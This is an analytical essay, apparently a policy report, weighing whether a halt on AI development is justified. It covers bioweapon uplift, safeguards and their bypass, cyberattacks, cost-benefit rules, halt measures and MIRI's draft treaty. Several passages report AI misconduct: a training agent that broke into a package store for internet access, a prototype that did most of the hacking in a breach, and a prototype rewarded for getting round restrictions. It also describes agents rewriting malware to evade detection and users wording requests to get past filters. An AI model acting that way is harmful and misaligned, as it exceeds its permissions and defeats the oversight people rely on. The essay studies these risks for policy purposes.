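The filters had mixed success in the other cases. One researcher was studying how a dangerous animal virus adapts to mammals. The filters limited this researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which Anthropic judges gave mostly clerical help. Another user had the much stronger Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on a family of dangerous viruses in about an hour. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The last two cases involved toxins, which do not spread from person to person. The filters hardly interfered in these cases because Anthropic had designed the filters to keep novices away from known weapons of mass killing.

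These users were trained scientists, several of them with state support, rather than the lone amateurs that warnings usually describe. The cases show that skilled people want this help and will go to some trouble to get it, but not that anyone is building a weapon. Anthropic says they are not evidence of an imminent threat. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders cannot check any of this. Even the scientists' own intentions would be a poor guide to what the research was for. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed their work was basic or defensive science.

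### Skill, materials and medicine

Sceptics object that reading about laboratory work doesn't give someone the skill to do it. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told the Hindustan Times that making a virus is not as simple as following a recipe, and knowing why a delicate experiment failed takes practice. In Active Site's study, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. The participants who had AI also found it less helpful by the end than they had in the second week.

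Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply on behalf of SecureBio that the simplest kind of biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. One result of the trial supports them, since more than half of the novices *without* AI successfully grew cells, a task that specialists had expected to depend on skills learned from a mentor. Most people in both groups failed at the more complex tasks. Lack of skill is therefore a bigger obstacle for some tasks than others, and a patient attacker could practise for longer than the trial's eight weeks.

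An attacker would also need to obtain materials and equipment without attracting attention. In the trial, Active Site provided a laboratory stocked with everything the tasks required. It also simplified some of the work and never asked anyone to carry out the whole process. The chance that a novice could make a weapon must therefore be far lower than the trial's 5% success rate. These differences are a weaker reason to dismiss the danger from experts, who may already work in a suitable laboratory.

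A third objection is that AI also helps the defence. The United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, is meant to speed up work on vaccines and medicines and to prevent misuse. Homeland Security News Wire mentions a start-up, Radical Numerics, whose AI model is said to identify natural and engineered pathogens. In the model of attacks above, better medicine reduces the deaths from each attack, and halving those deaths would offset a doubling of the attackers' chances.

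The difficulty is that a new vaccine still needs testing, manufacture and delivery however quickly AI designs it, and a contagious disease spreads in the meantime. Early detection may help more, because it lets every other measure start sooner. The delay does not make defence hopeless, but it means that a model which helps attackers and defenders equally could still increase the risk.

### Filters, DNA orders and open-weight models

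Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, separate programs that read conversations and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic also lists monitoring conversations afterwards, controlling who gets access, rewarding people who find weaknesses, and protecting the weights from theft. All of these can fail. Users have found wordings that get past the restrictions, and one expert compared the protections to a "flimsy wooden fence". A deeper problem is that someone developing a vaccine may ask the same question as someone developing a weapon. Anthropic has concluded that filters cannot solve this problem, and that it can safely offer a model's most advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted.

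These measures offer almost no protection with open-weight models, because users can run them without a classifier and retrain them to stop refusing. Keeping a leading model's weights secret is only a partial solution, because other developers can train their own models on its answers. Anthropic says that since February 2026 it has disrupted further unauthorised campaigns to do this by seven Chinese laboratories, and that it counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba alone between May and July. Anthropic's own research found that a model trained this way can gain dangerous biological abilities even if the answers contain little biology. The new model does not inherit the safeguards of the model it learned from, and Alibaba is among the developers that release open-weight models.

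The safeguards on leading models therefore delay misuse only until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. If that takes a year, anyone will soon be able to download a model that gives the better laboratory advice Rodriguez and colleagues found in 2026 models.

Screening DNA orders works regardless of which AI model an attacker used. Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening has mostly been voluntary. In The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, a DNA supplier calls for making it compulsory. Scientists, security experts and former White House officials ask for the same in an *Open Letter* in GEN (2026).

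On 5 November 2026 the White House introduced a DNA screening policy that covers only some buyers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that life scientists with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which must screen orders, verify customers and report suspicious requests. The policy also covers machines that make DNA in the laboratory, and researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. It takes full effect in October 2027. Private companies and individuals, the buyers an amateur attacker would most resemble, are exempt unless Congress passes one of two pending bills.

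Specialists gave the policy qualified praise. In Wang (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report on the new rules, the geneticist Kevin Esvelt says that they will make misuse harder but that exempting very short sequences leaves a loophole. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that many older DNA machines remain in use, that the policy applies only in the United States, and that people can alter a pathogen without ordering DNA. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about other countries, because foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep their American customers.

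AI can also make the screening itself less effective. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a Microsoft-led study in which AI design tools produced variants of harmful proteins that differed enough from the originals to get past the suppliers' software. Screeners can improve their software in response, but anyone can download many of the design tools they would be defending against.

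### Cyberattacks, where the harm is already visible

AI-assisted cyberattacks have had actual victims, while the evidence on biological weapons consists of tests, trials and suspicious requests. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security software had detected its hacking tools, and rewrote the tools until they were no longer detected. In another case, criminals used AI agents to do nearly all of the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

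Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concludes from these cases that technical skill no longer separates the dangerous attackers from the rest, and that how well they organise their AI tools matters more. People fear the same effect in biology, where AI would give many more people an ability that only a few used to have.

Such methods have spread quickly. In November 2025 Anthropic described a campaign that it suspected was state-sponsored and that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026 it had found the same methods used by every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals acting alone. Anyone can now download software that does much of the work of directing AI agents. But Anthropic picked its cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common these attacks have become.

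Cyberattacks are only a limited guide to the risk of biological attacks. A hacker needs no laboratory, learns within seconds whether an attempt has worked and can try again at once. Far more people also want to steal money than to kill millions. The damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks so far is nowhere near catastrophic, and according to Anthropic, AI mainly lets attackers work faster, reach more targets and use fewer resources. So although these attacks are strong evidence that safeguards do not keep useful abilities away from criminals, they do little to show that AI will help someone cause a pandemic.

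### Catastrophe without an AI agent

The argument from misuse requires fewer assumptions about AI than the argument from rogue agents. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classes the risk from biological and similar weapons as intentional, caused by humans and dependent on a model that works well. The model does not need to have its own aims, deceive anyone or escape. Of the three properties in Carlsmith's account of dangerous AI, it needs only advanced capability, because a human user can provide the planning and strategic awareness.

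This may make misuse the easier problem for crimes that need constant direction, such as running a large network of hacked computers. A person can direct only so many projects at once, may make mistakes, and leaves traces that the police know how to follow. This is less reassuring for a disease, which needs no direction once it is spreading.

Misuse does not require superintelligence either. A model becomes dangerous once it can supply whatever an attacker lacks. That threshold depends on the attacker and the weapon, not on how the model compares with the best human organisations. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible, or that software cannot want anything, can still accept this part of the case. The second premise is also easier to defend here than for an escaped agent, because the harm of a pandemic that kills millions needs no further explanation. The first premise is harder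 to defend, because the best trial found little uplift and nobody has published a comparable trial using the models of 2026.

If such an attack happened, the model would have done what its user asked, so people would have lost control of a technology rather than an agent. Governments have long tried to control dangerous technologies by restricting materials that are hard to make and easy to count, such as explosives and enriched uranium. Model weights are also hard to make, but anyone who has them can copy them at almost no cost.

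## How large a risk would justify a halt

A catastrophe can be possible but too unlikely to justify stopping AI development. The argument's third premise is that the risk outweighs what the world would lose by a halt. Testing this premise requires measuring both in the same unit, and lives are the simplest unit to start with.

### The rule in lives

A one-year halt is worthwhile if the fall in the yearly probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the harm a catastrophe would do, exceeds the benefits that the halt delays plus any new risk it creates. In symbols:

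Δp × H > B + R

Here Δp is the fall in the yearly probability of a catastrophe, and H is the number of deaths it would cause. B is the number of people who die because benefits such as new medicines arrive a year later. R is the expected number of deaths from dangers that the halt itself creates, for instance by helping less careful rivals.

Suppose, for illustration, that a year's delay leads to one million deaths by slowing medical progress, that R is zero, and that a halt cuts the yearly risk of catastrophe from 0.5% to 0.25%. If the catastrophe would kill 100 million people, a year's halt saves 0.0025 × 100 million = 250,000 lives on average, a quarter of the number lost to the delay. If it would kill all eight billion people, the halt saves 20 million lives on average, twenty times the number lost to the delay.

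The smallest fall in risk that would justify the halt is the harm from the delay, measured in deaths, divided by the catastrophe's death toll. It is 1 percentage point for a catastrophe that kills 100 million people and 0.0125 percentage points for extinction. The table gives this break-even fall for other assumptions.

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Delay costs 100,000 lives | Delay costs 1 million lives | Delay costs 10 million lives |
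|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 100 million | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 billion | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 8 billion | 0.00125% | 0.0125% | 0.125% |

A halt can lower the yearly risk by one percentage point only if that risk is at least 1% to begin with. If a halt can only halve the risk, the risk must start at 2% a year, which means about an 18% chance of catastrophe within ten years. Someone who argues for a halt without appealing to extinction needs probabilities 80 times as high as someone who warns of extinction.

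In practice a disaster might begin as one kind and end as the other. In the example above, the halt breaks even if about one in 26 catastrophes ends in extinction and the rest kill 100 million people. The result is very sensitive to this fraction. Vermeer's team at RAND thought it would be immensely difficult for an AI to cause extinction even if it tried, so the real fraction may well be lower.

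The rule also overstates the benefit of a halt if the halt only delays the danger by a year. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) distinguishes between state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given ability in the world, and step hazard, the danger of moving on to a stronger model that nobody yet understands. State hazard continues during a halt. Step hazard stops but returns when development resumes, unless researchers have learned how to take the step more safely. In Gan's main example, a company that devotes all its computing power to safety research halves the danger every 2.9 months. That figure comes from fitting Gan's model to another group's guesses, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured the actual rate.

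### What a year's delay would cost

The figure of a million lives is also a guess. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, so a million is 1.6% of the total. Better AI would save few of these people in the year of the halt itself. But if it eventually led to treatments that saved a million people a year, a halt that delayed the whole schedule by a year would mean a million fewer lives saved.

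The full benefit could be much larger. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, and if the cures require better models than we have now, a year's delay might lead to tens of millions of deaths. If it led to 30 million, a halt would have to cut the yearly risk of a catastrophe that kills 100 million people by 30 percentage points to prevent as many deaths as it caused.

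There are also reasons to think a million is too high. Medical researchers would keep the models they already have. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of human level would lower death rates quickly, because many new treatments need long clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world. This lag delays the benefits with or without a halt, so it does not by itself make a halt less harmful. But if existing models already produce more candidate treatments than doctors can test, a year without better models may delay very few treatments.

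Stating the rule in money lets it include economic losses. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the value American government agencies place on a life when they set safety policy, roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000.

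We can apply the same price to the example above, in which a catastrophe kills 100 million people, or one person in 80. A halt that made it 0.25 percentage points less likely would be worth about $310 to each American, or less than 0.4% of a year's output per person. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the halt would be worth $25,000 to each American, or nearly 30% of a year's output per person.

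Suppose the botnet that Amodei fears would do $500 billion of damage, and a halt cuts its yearly chance from 20% to 10%. The halt then saves $50 billion on average. One per cent of American output is more than $310 billion, according to Stanford GSB (2026). If better AI would eventually raise output by just 1%, and only in the United States, a year's delay would cost over six times what the halt saves. The halt would have to cut the botnet's yearly chance by 62 percentage points to break even. Damage to property and business on this scale is therefore a poor reason for a halt, unless it also leads to many deaths.

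Jones uses these prices to argue for spending money on safety. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of their country's output when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and he thinks many experts would put the danger from AI over the next decade at least that high. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of output every year to reduce the risk is worthwhile, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. But he assumes that AI development continues, so his result supports more safety research at least as much as it supports a halt.

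### What the published probabilities measure

Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The Straits Times reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic sees a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans in the next decade. Elon Musk has put the chance that AI destroys humanity as high as 20%, and Amodei sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

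In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, gives a much higher number, 75%, for the chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The number is for an imagined case in which developers move at full speed and take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. The group says it is highly uncertain and offers the number only as an illustration.

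None of these figures can be used directly in the rule. Most are about extinction or a permanent takeover, which people mainly expect from AI that is smarter than we are. Hubinger was backing up a former colleague's warning about a race towards superintelligence. Musk's and Amodei's figures have no date, and "really, really badly" could mean almost any number of deaths. The AI Futures Project's 18 months would be spent largely below superintelligence, but its 75% does not separate the danger during that time from the danger at the end. Most such estimates also don't include how far a halt would lower the risk.

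Using estimates like Hubinger's to justify a halt means returning to the argument from superintelligence. His 10% in a decade is about 1% a year, over 80 times the break-even fall in extinction risk, so a halt would be justified even if it removed only a small part of the risk.

Estimates for weaker AI are much harder to find. Paul Christiano's "reasonable chance" of a disaster with very many deaths within six months comes closest, but he did not put a number on it. The made-up figures for biological attacks in the previous section came to 13,000 extra expected deaths a year. Even if a halt prevented all of them, that would be less than a seventieth of the million deaths that the delay is assumed to cause.

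Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes a way to get better estimates. Forecasting systems built on leading models would have read-only access to every major developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each would estimate the probability of specific disasters, such as a biological one, over the next 1 to 12 months, and a high enough estimate would trigger regulation. These are the right quantities for the rule. The forecasts would be hard to check, though, because they concern events that have never happened, and the forecasters would share the weaknesses of the models they were judging.

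The third premise is so far unproven for catastrophes humanity would recover from. A risk of 2% a year is not absurd after the incidents of 2026, but nobody has published good evidence that the risk is so high.

### Bostrom on the price of waiting

Bostrom's analysis is about superintelligence and counts only the interests of people now alive. He thinks AI development should be compared to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, not to Russian roulette, because we are all going to die anyway.

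He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, that is, when *x* is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

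Waiting may be better than launching now or never launching, because safety research can lower the risk in the meantime. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of zero for a starting risk of 5%, about eight months for 20%, and over nine years for 50%. In his more detailed models, the best plan is often to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely, since researchers will learn the most about safety once they can study the real system.

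In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls this kind of case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his calculations do not by themselves support any particular policy, and when he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he added that it leaves out other important factors, such as the interests of future generations. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader objected that ordinary people also want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as for the world not to end.

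Weaker AI could hardly give anyone a thousand extra years, so the benefits in this calculation are far smaller, but so is the harm. Bostrom notes that *x* can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Suppose that AI short of superintelligence would add just one year to the 40 that people have left. The limit on *x* is then 1 − 40/41, or 2.4%. A catastrophe that killed 100 million people would kill 1.25% of humanity, so by this standard we should accept it even if it were certain. Few people would agree, which suggests that they care about more than life-years. Still, the result shows how hard it is to justify a permanent halt by a catastrophe of this size. A one-year halt is easier to justify because it gives up only one year of progress.

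Bostrom considers the dangers of AI just below human level. He thinks it could spread the ability to make biological weapons, make vast swarms of autonomous drones possible or help set off a major war. He argues that these dangers favor a shorter pause, because people would be exposed to them while waiting for a superintelligence that might protect them. In his model, the effect is fairly small if the death rate only doubles. His argument is a real objection to stopping after dangerous models have appeared. It has much less force against stopping before then, and none for a reader who doubts that superintelligence is coming or that it would protect anyone.

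### Jones on growth and extinction

Economic growth is the other large benefit that a halt would delay. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. Society should use it if the risk is below 1 − U₀/U₁, where U₀ is total well-being without the AI and U₁ is total well-being with it if all goes well. Jones assumes that a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in a year, which is roughly the American figure.

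The acceptable risk depends heavily on how fast extra income loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number called γ. If γ is close to 1, every doubling of income does about the same amount of good, and society should accept a 35% risk of extinction. If γ is 2 or more, the good that income can do has a ceiling, and the acceptable risk is far lower. The last two rows of this table apply Jones's formula to invented figures for weaker AI.

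| Effect of the AI if all goes well | Largest acceptable risk of extinction if γ = 2 | If γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite income | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 29% | 26.5% |
| 3% growth | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 3% growth and a death rate 5% lower | 4.1% | 3.2% |

Medical gains from AI justify accepting more risk than income gains do. Infinite income is barely better than 10% growth, but longer lives make much larger risks acceptable because they directly offset the risk of death. Even a 5% fall in the death rate more than doubles the risk that society should accept from the weaker AI. The strongest economic case against a halt is therefore medical, and it depends on whether better models would bring new treatments sooner.

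Like Bostrom's formula, this one treats the certain death of 1% of humanity as no worse than a 1% chance of extinction. At γ = 2, it implies that society should accept the certain death of 100 million people in return for 3% growth instead of 2%. Jones acknowledges that many people would not treat the two kinds of risk alike, and that this could justify more caution. But people who distinguish them usually think extinction is worse, which doesn't strengthen the case for a halt based on a recoverable catastrophe.

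The table compares using an AI with never using it. Jones also has a simpler model in which society decides how long to keep using the AI, so it suits a temporary halt better. In this model, society should continue for another year as long as six times the yearly risk of death is less than the extra growth. If weaker AI adds one percentage point of growth, society should stop when the yearly risk of extinction passes about 0.17%. For a catastrophe that kills one person in 80, the threshold is about 13% a year, so a halt requires a much larger risk than the 1% in the first example.

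*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) explains why the weight we give to the future matters so much. If future people count as much as we do, a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value, and no amount of growth can make up for losing it. If the future counts for less the further away it is, faster growth now might be worth even certain extinction later. A catastrophe from which humanity recovers leaves most of that future intact, so concern for future generations widens the gap between how bad extinction is and how bad a recoverable catastrophe is.

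### Limits on risk in other industries

Regulators of dangerous industries set limits on risk as well as weighing costs and benefits. The American aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per hour of flight. The American nuclear regulator uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, calls this kind of limit a "risk threshold" in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Such a threshold usually combines a probability with a degree of harm. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* called on governments to learn from aviation and nuclear power.

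The AI Futures Project proposes such a limit, under which "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month". Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk. One per cent a month is about 1 in 73,000 an hour, nearly 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the harm would be vastly greater than that of a plane crash. Three companies just inside the limit would together run about a 30% risk of existential catastrophe in a year. The group admits this is enormously high. It based the number on what the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China, not on how much risk anyone ought to tolerate.

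Supporters of a halt could ask for the aviation standard instead. No developer of leading models could show that it met such a standard, so development would have to stop until one could. The standard works in aviation because engineers can measure how often a part fails and calculate how often several will fail together. Nobody can measure how often a new kind of AI model will cause a catastrophe, so the standard would in effect ban any model whose risk is hard to estimate, including some that are quite safe.

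AI companies have done little to set their own risk limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated the safety policies of 12 companies against criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk.

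Gan examines whether a company could keep to a monthly risk limit without falling more than a year behind schedule. In the main example, which uses the AI Futures Project's figure of 75%, the company can do so only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed. At 69%, it can succeed by spending a year solely on safety research and then resuming development. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services. So a strict limit might require a temporary halt. But the catastrophe in this example is an irreversible loss of control, and the calculation would look much less favourable for a disaster from which people recover.

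### Precaution and consent

Some people doubt that it makes sense to multiply probabilities as uncertain as these. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) defends the simpler principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the more unlikely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Price also criticises commentators who dismiss the catastrophic risks of AI because they want us to worry about its short-term harms instead, and asks why we shouldn't care about both.

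A small chance of catastrophe is a good reason to take a danger seriously, but it isn't enough to justify a halt, which could have unlikely and terrible effects of its own. Bostrom mentions enforcement that turns totalitarian, and a sudden leap in AI's abilities when the halt ends. Precaution is more useful when one mistake is easier to correct than the other. Governments can end a halt if it proves unnecessary, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after discovering that it is dangerous. That favours a short halt with a fixed end over no halt, though ending the halt can't help patients who have died waiting for a treatment.

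Another objection is that the people who would bear the risk never agreed to it. Jacob Coxon, who had worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused them of "gambling with our lives". Bostrom's comparison with surgery is weakest here, because a patient can refuse an operation. The people in charge may also want to take larger risks than the rest of us. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to gamble even more.

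But people who would die without a new treatment have not agreed to a halt either. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally have the most to gain from faster development, while people who are young and comfortable have less to lose by waiting. Any decision will therefore impose a risk on someone who would have chosen differently.

Still, most of us think it is worse to put someone in danger than to be slow in finding a cure. The rule can reflect this by giving extra weight to deaths that AI causes. In the first example, a halt saved 250,000 people from AI but lost a million to diseases that later medicine might have cured. The harm and benefit would be equal if each death from AI counted as much as four deaths from those diseases. Many people would find that weight reasonable, so the objection from consent could support the third premise in cases where a plain count of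 lives does not.

The public should decide how much extra weight to give these deaths, since nobody can ask eight billion people individually. Societies already accept risks from cars and power stations under laws that most people at risk had no direct part in making. Amodei also thinks society must have a say, and he gives time for public debate as one reason to slow down. With that time, the public might choose a halt or decide that the medicines are worth the risk.

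## What a halt would stop

If the public chose a halt, it would gain something in return for its losses only if, as the fourth premise states, the halt would substantially reduce the risk. People use the word "halt" for at least four measures. Developers could stop training models that need more than a set amount of computing, stop releasing new models, stop using new models inside their own companies, or withdraw models that people already use.

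By the end of 2026 companies or governments had tried or proposed a mild version of each. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, though smaller experiments continue. Amodei also wants a regulator that can block the release of models that prove too dangerous. According to InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026), Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before using it to speed up further development. Thezvi's blog post *AI #173* describes how the White House used export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June.

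### Four measures against four dangers

In the table below, a hosted model is one that the developer runs on its own computers, so users can only send it requests.

| Measure | Rogue deployment inside a company | Rogue replication | Misuse of a hosted model | Misuse of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training above a computing limit | No stronger agents, but present ones stay at work | No stronger models to escape, but present weights can still get out | No stronger models, but present ones stay on sale | No stronger models beyond those already trained, but published ones remain |
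| No new releases | No effect | Little effect, since secret weights can still get out | Keeps stronger models from the public | No new weights, but published ones remain |
| No internal use of new models | Prevents it with new models, if the ban covers tests and training | Closes one way out, but thieves can still take the weights | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Withdrawal of models in use | Ends it, if the company stops its own use too | Stops new escapes of running models, but not copies already out | Ends it for the withdrawn models | Nobody can carry it out in full |

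Only the training limit does something about all four dangers, and it does so only by preventing future models. That is enough for someone who thinks present models are tolerable but the next ones may not be. METR's assessment of Anthropic's July models fits this position well, because it rested mainly on their limited capability. Someone who thinks that summer's attacks show present models are already too dangerous needs the measure in the last row, because stopping development would leave those models running and give people more time to find harmful uses for them.

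A stop on releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the model that did most of the hacking as an internal prototype that it never intended to release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, adds that Europe's rules may not cover that model. A limit on computing might not have prevented the attack either. OpenAI had trained the prototype differently from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, but the two were comparable in scale, so a limit that allowed one would probably have allowed both.

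A ban on internal use would have prevented the attack, but only if it covered tests. It would also have had to cover training to prevent the events that led up to the attack. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent that could not reach some files it needed tried to break into the store of software packages to get internet access. Models now learn to act as agents by carrying out tasks during training, so a company cannot train an agent without using it.

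An organisation can withdraw a model quickly when it holds all the copies. By 25 July, five days after connecting the attack with its agents, OpenAI had locked away the prototype's weights and stopped all training and use of it. But it found another version from the same family still running, and didn't shut that down until the 29th. Governments can also act fast, though not always wisely. The White House acted in June because users could get Fable 5 to find security flaws by asking it to fix code, but according to thezvi, older models that stayed on sale found the same flaws easily. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the governor's advisers want the state to be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* notes that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, contains a similar power.

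None of this works on published weights, because nobody knows where all the copies are. A halt could still keep better models from being published, which matters a great deal if the danger grows with capability. A training limit alone would not do this at first, because companies could still publish models they had finished before the halt, and developers who were behind could train up to the limit. Open-weight models would therefore keep improving until they reached the level at which the leaders had stopped. A halt meant to prevent misuse has to forbid publishing powerful weights as well as training new models.

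### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI has published a draft treaty, with commentary, that details how governments might enforce a halt (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The United States and China would lead a coalition that stops the development of more capable general-purpose AI, perhaps for decades. The aim is to prevent superintelligence, but Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would also reduce other dangers, such as misuse, so people who do not worry about misalignment may support it too.

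The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. No new model may use more than 10²⁴. A training run above 10²² needs approval and monitoring, and may use only techniques on an approved list. Developers may train an older model further, but with no more than 10²³ operations. These limits are low enough that two open-weight models from 2025 exceeded the maximum for a new model. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that maximum, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times.

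Inspectors can enforce such limits only if they know where the chips are. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Under the draft, any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would track down existing chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers. Inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips until someone develops tamper-resistant ways to check remotely how the chips are being used.

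The size of the permitted cluster follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations at full speed, and about four at a more realistic half speed, so cheating with one legal cluster would be very slow. The same chips could perform 10²² operations in a week or two, so small runs that need approval could easily escape notice.

The draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues say this is normally a bad idea, but they think it is necessary because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. The draft would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

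Countries that refuse to join would lose access to AI chips and to the machines that make them. If one of them worked towards superintelligence anyway, the coalition would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means.

Scher and colleagues would let existing models keep running because they regard them as safe. They warn that the agreement has to start before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Once a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, or can do a large part of AI research, governments have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which takes more invasive measures. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic suggests that models may already be able to do a large part of AI research. If so, a small group with a few existing models could carry on the forbidden research, and counting human experts would be a poor way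 to find it.

The draft has another gap that matters more for weaker AI than for superintelligence. Its research limits do not cover methods that leave a model's weights unchanged, such as better instructions. During the halt, people could keep improving the programs that turn a model into an agent, which might make the same model better at long tasks. These improvements could hardly turn a 2026 model into a superintelligence, but they might be enough to help a criminal.

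### How fast a computing limit goes out of date

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls to a third every year. If research continued at that pace, a model trained two years from now with 10²⁴ operations would match one trained today with nine times as many. After a little over four years, 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that matches one trained today with 10²⁶ (3⁴·² ≈ 100). Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the necessary computing by a factor of about seven, which is roughly two years of progress at the estimated rate.

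Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to figures that its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published that December (reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*). California's AI safety law uses 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. A halt on training frontier models, as the law defines them, would have let Anthropic train most of its 2026 models.

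MIRI's limit is a hundred times lower, so Kaplan's figures do not show that it would have failed, but they do show that it would need constant revision. If the computation needed to train a given model fell to a third each year, the equivalent of a model that took 10²⁵ operations could be trained within the limit after about two years. The limit would last longer if the research restrictions worked, but the halt would then depend on governments' ability to police ideas, which are much easier to hide than data centres.

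A limit could instead apply to what training produces. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki to base common limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers could not get round such a limit by using better methods, because it applies to the result rather than the computing used. But perplexity measures only the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replies that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that uses rewards.

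OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 scored about the same on the text-prediction measure (0.904, where lower is better), but 127 and 142.5 respectively on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 predicted text considerably better, at 0.876, but scored only 137 on the index. A limit on the text-prediction measure would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. It would also have encouraged developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, the stage in which OpenAI's prototype received rewards for getting round restrictions.

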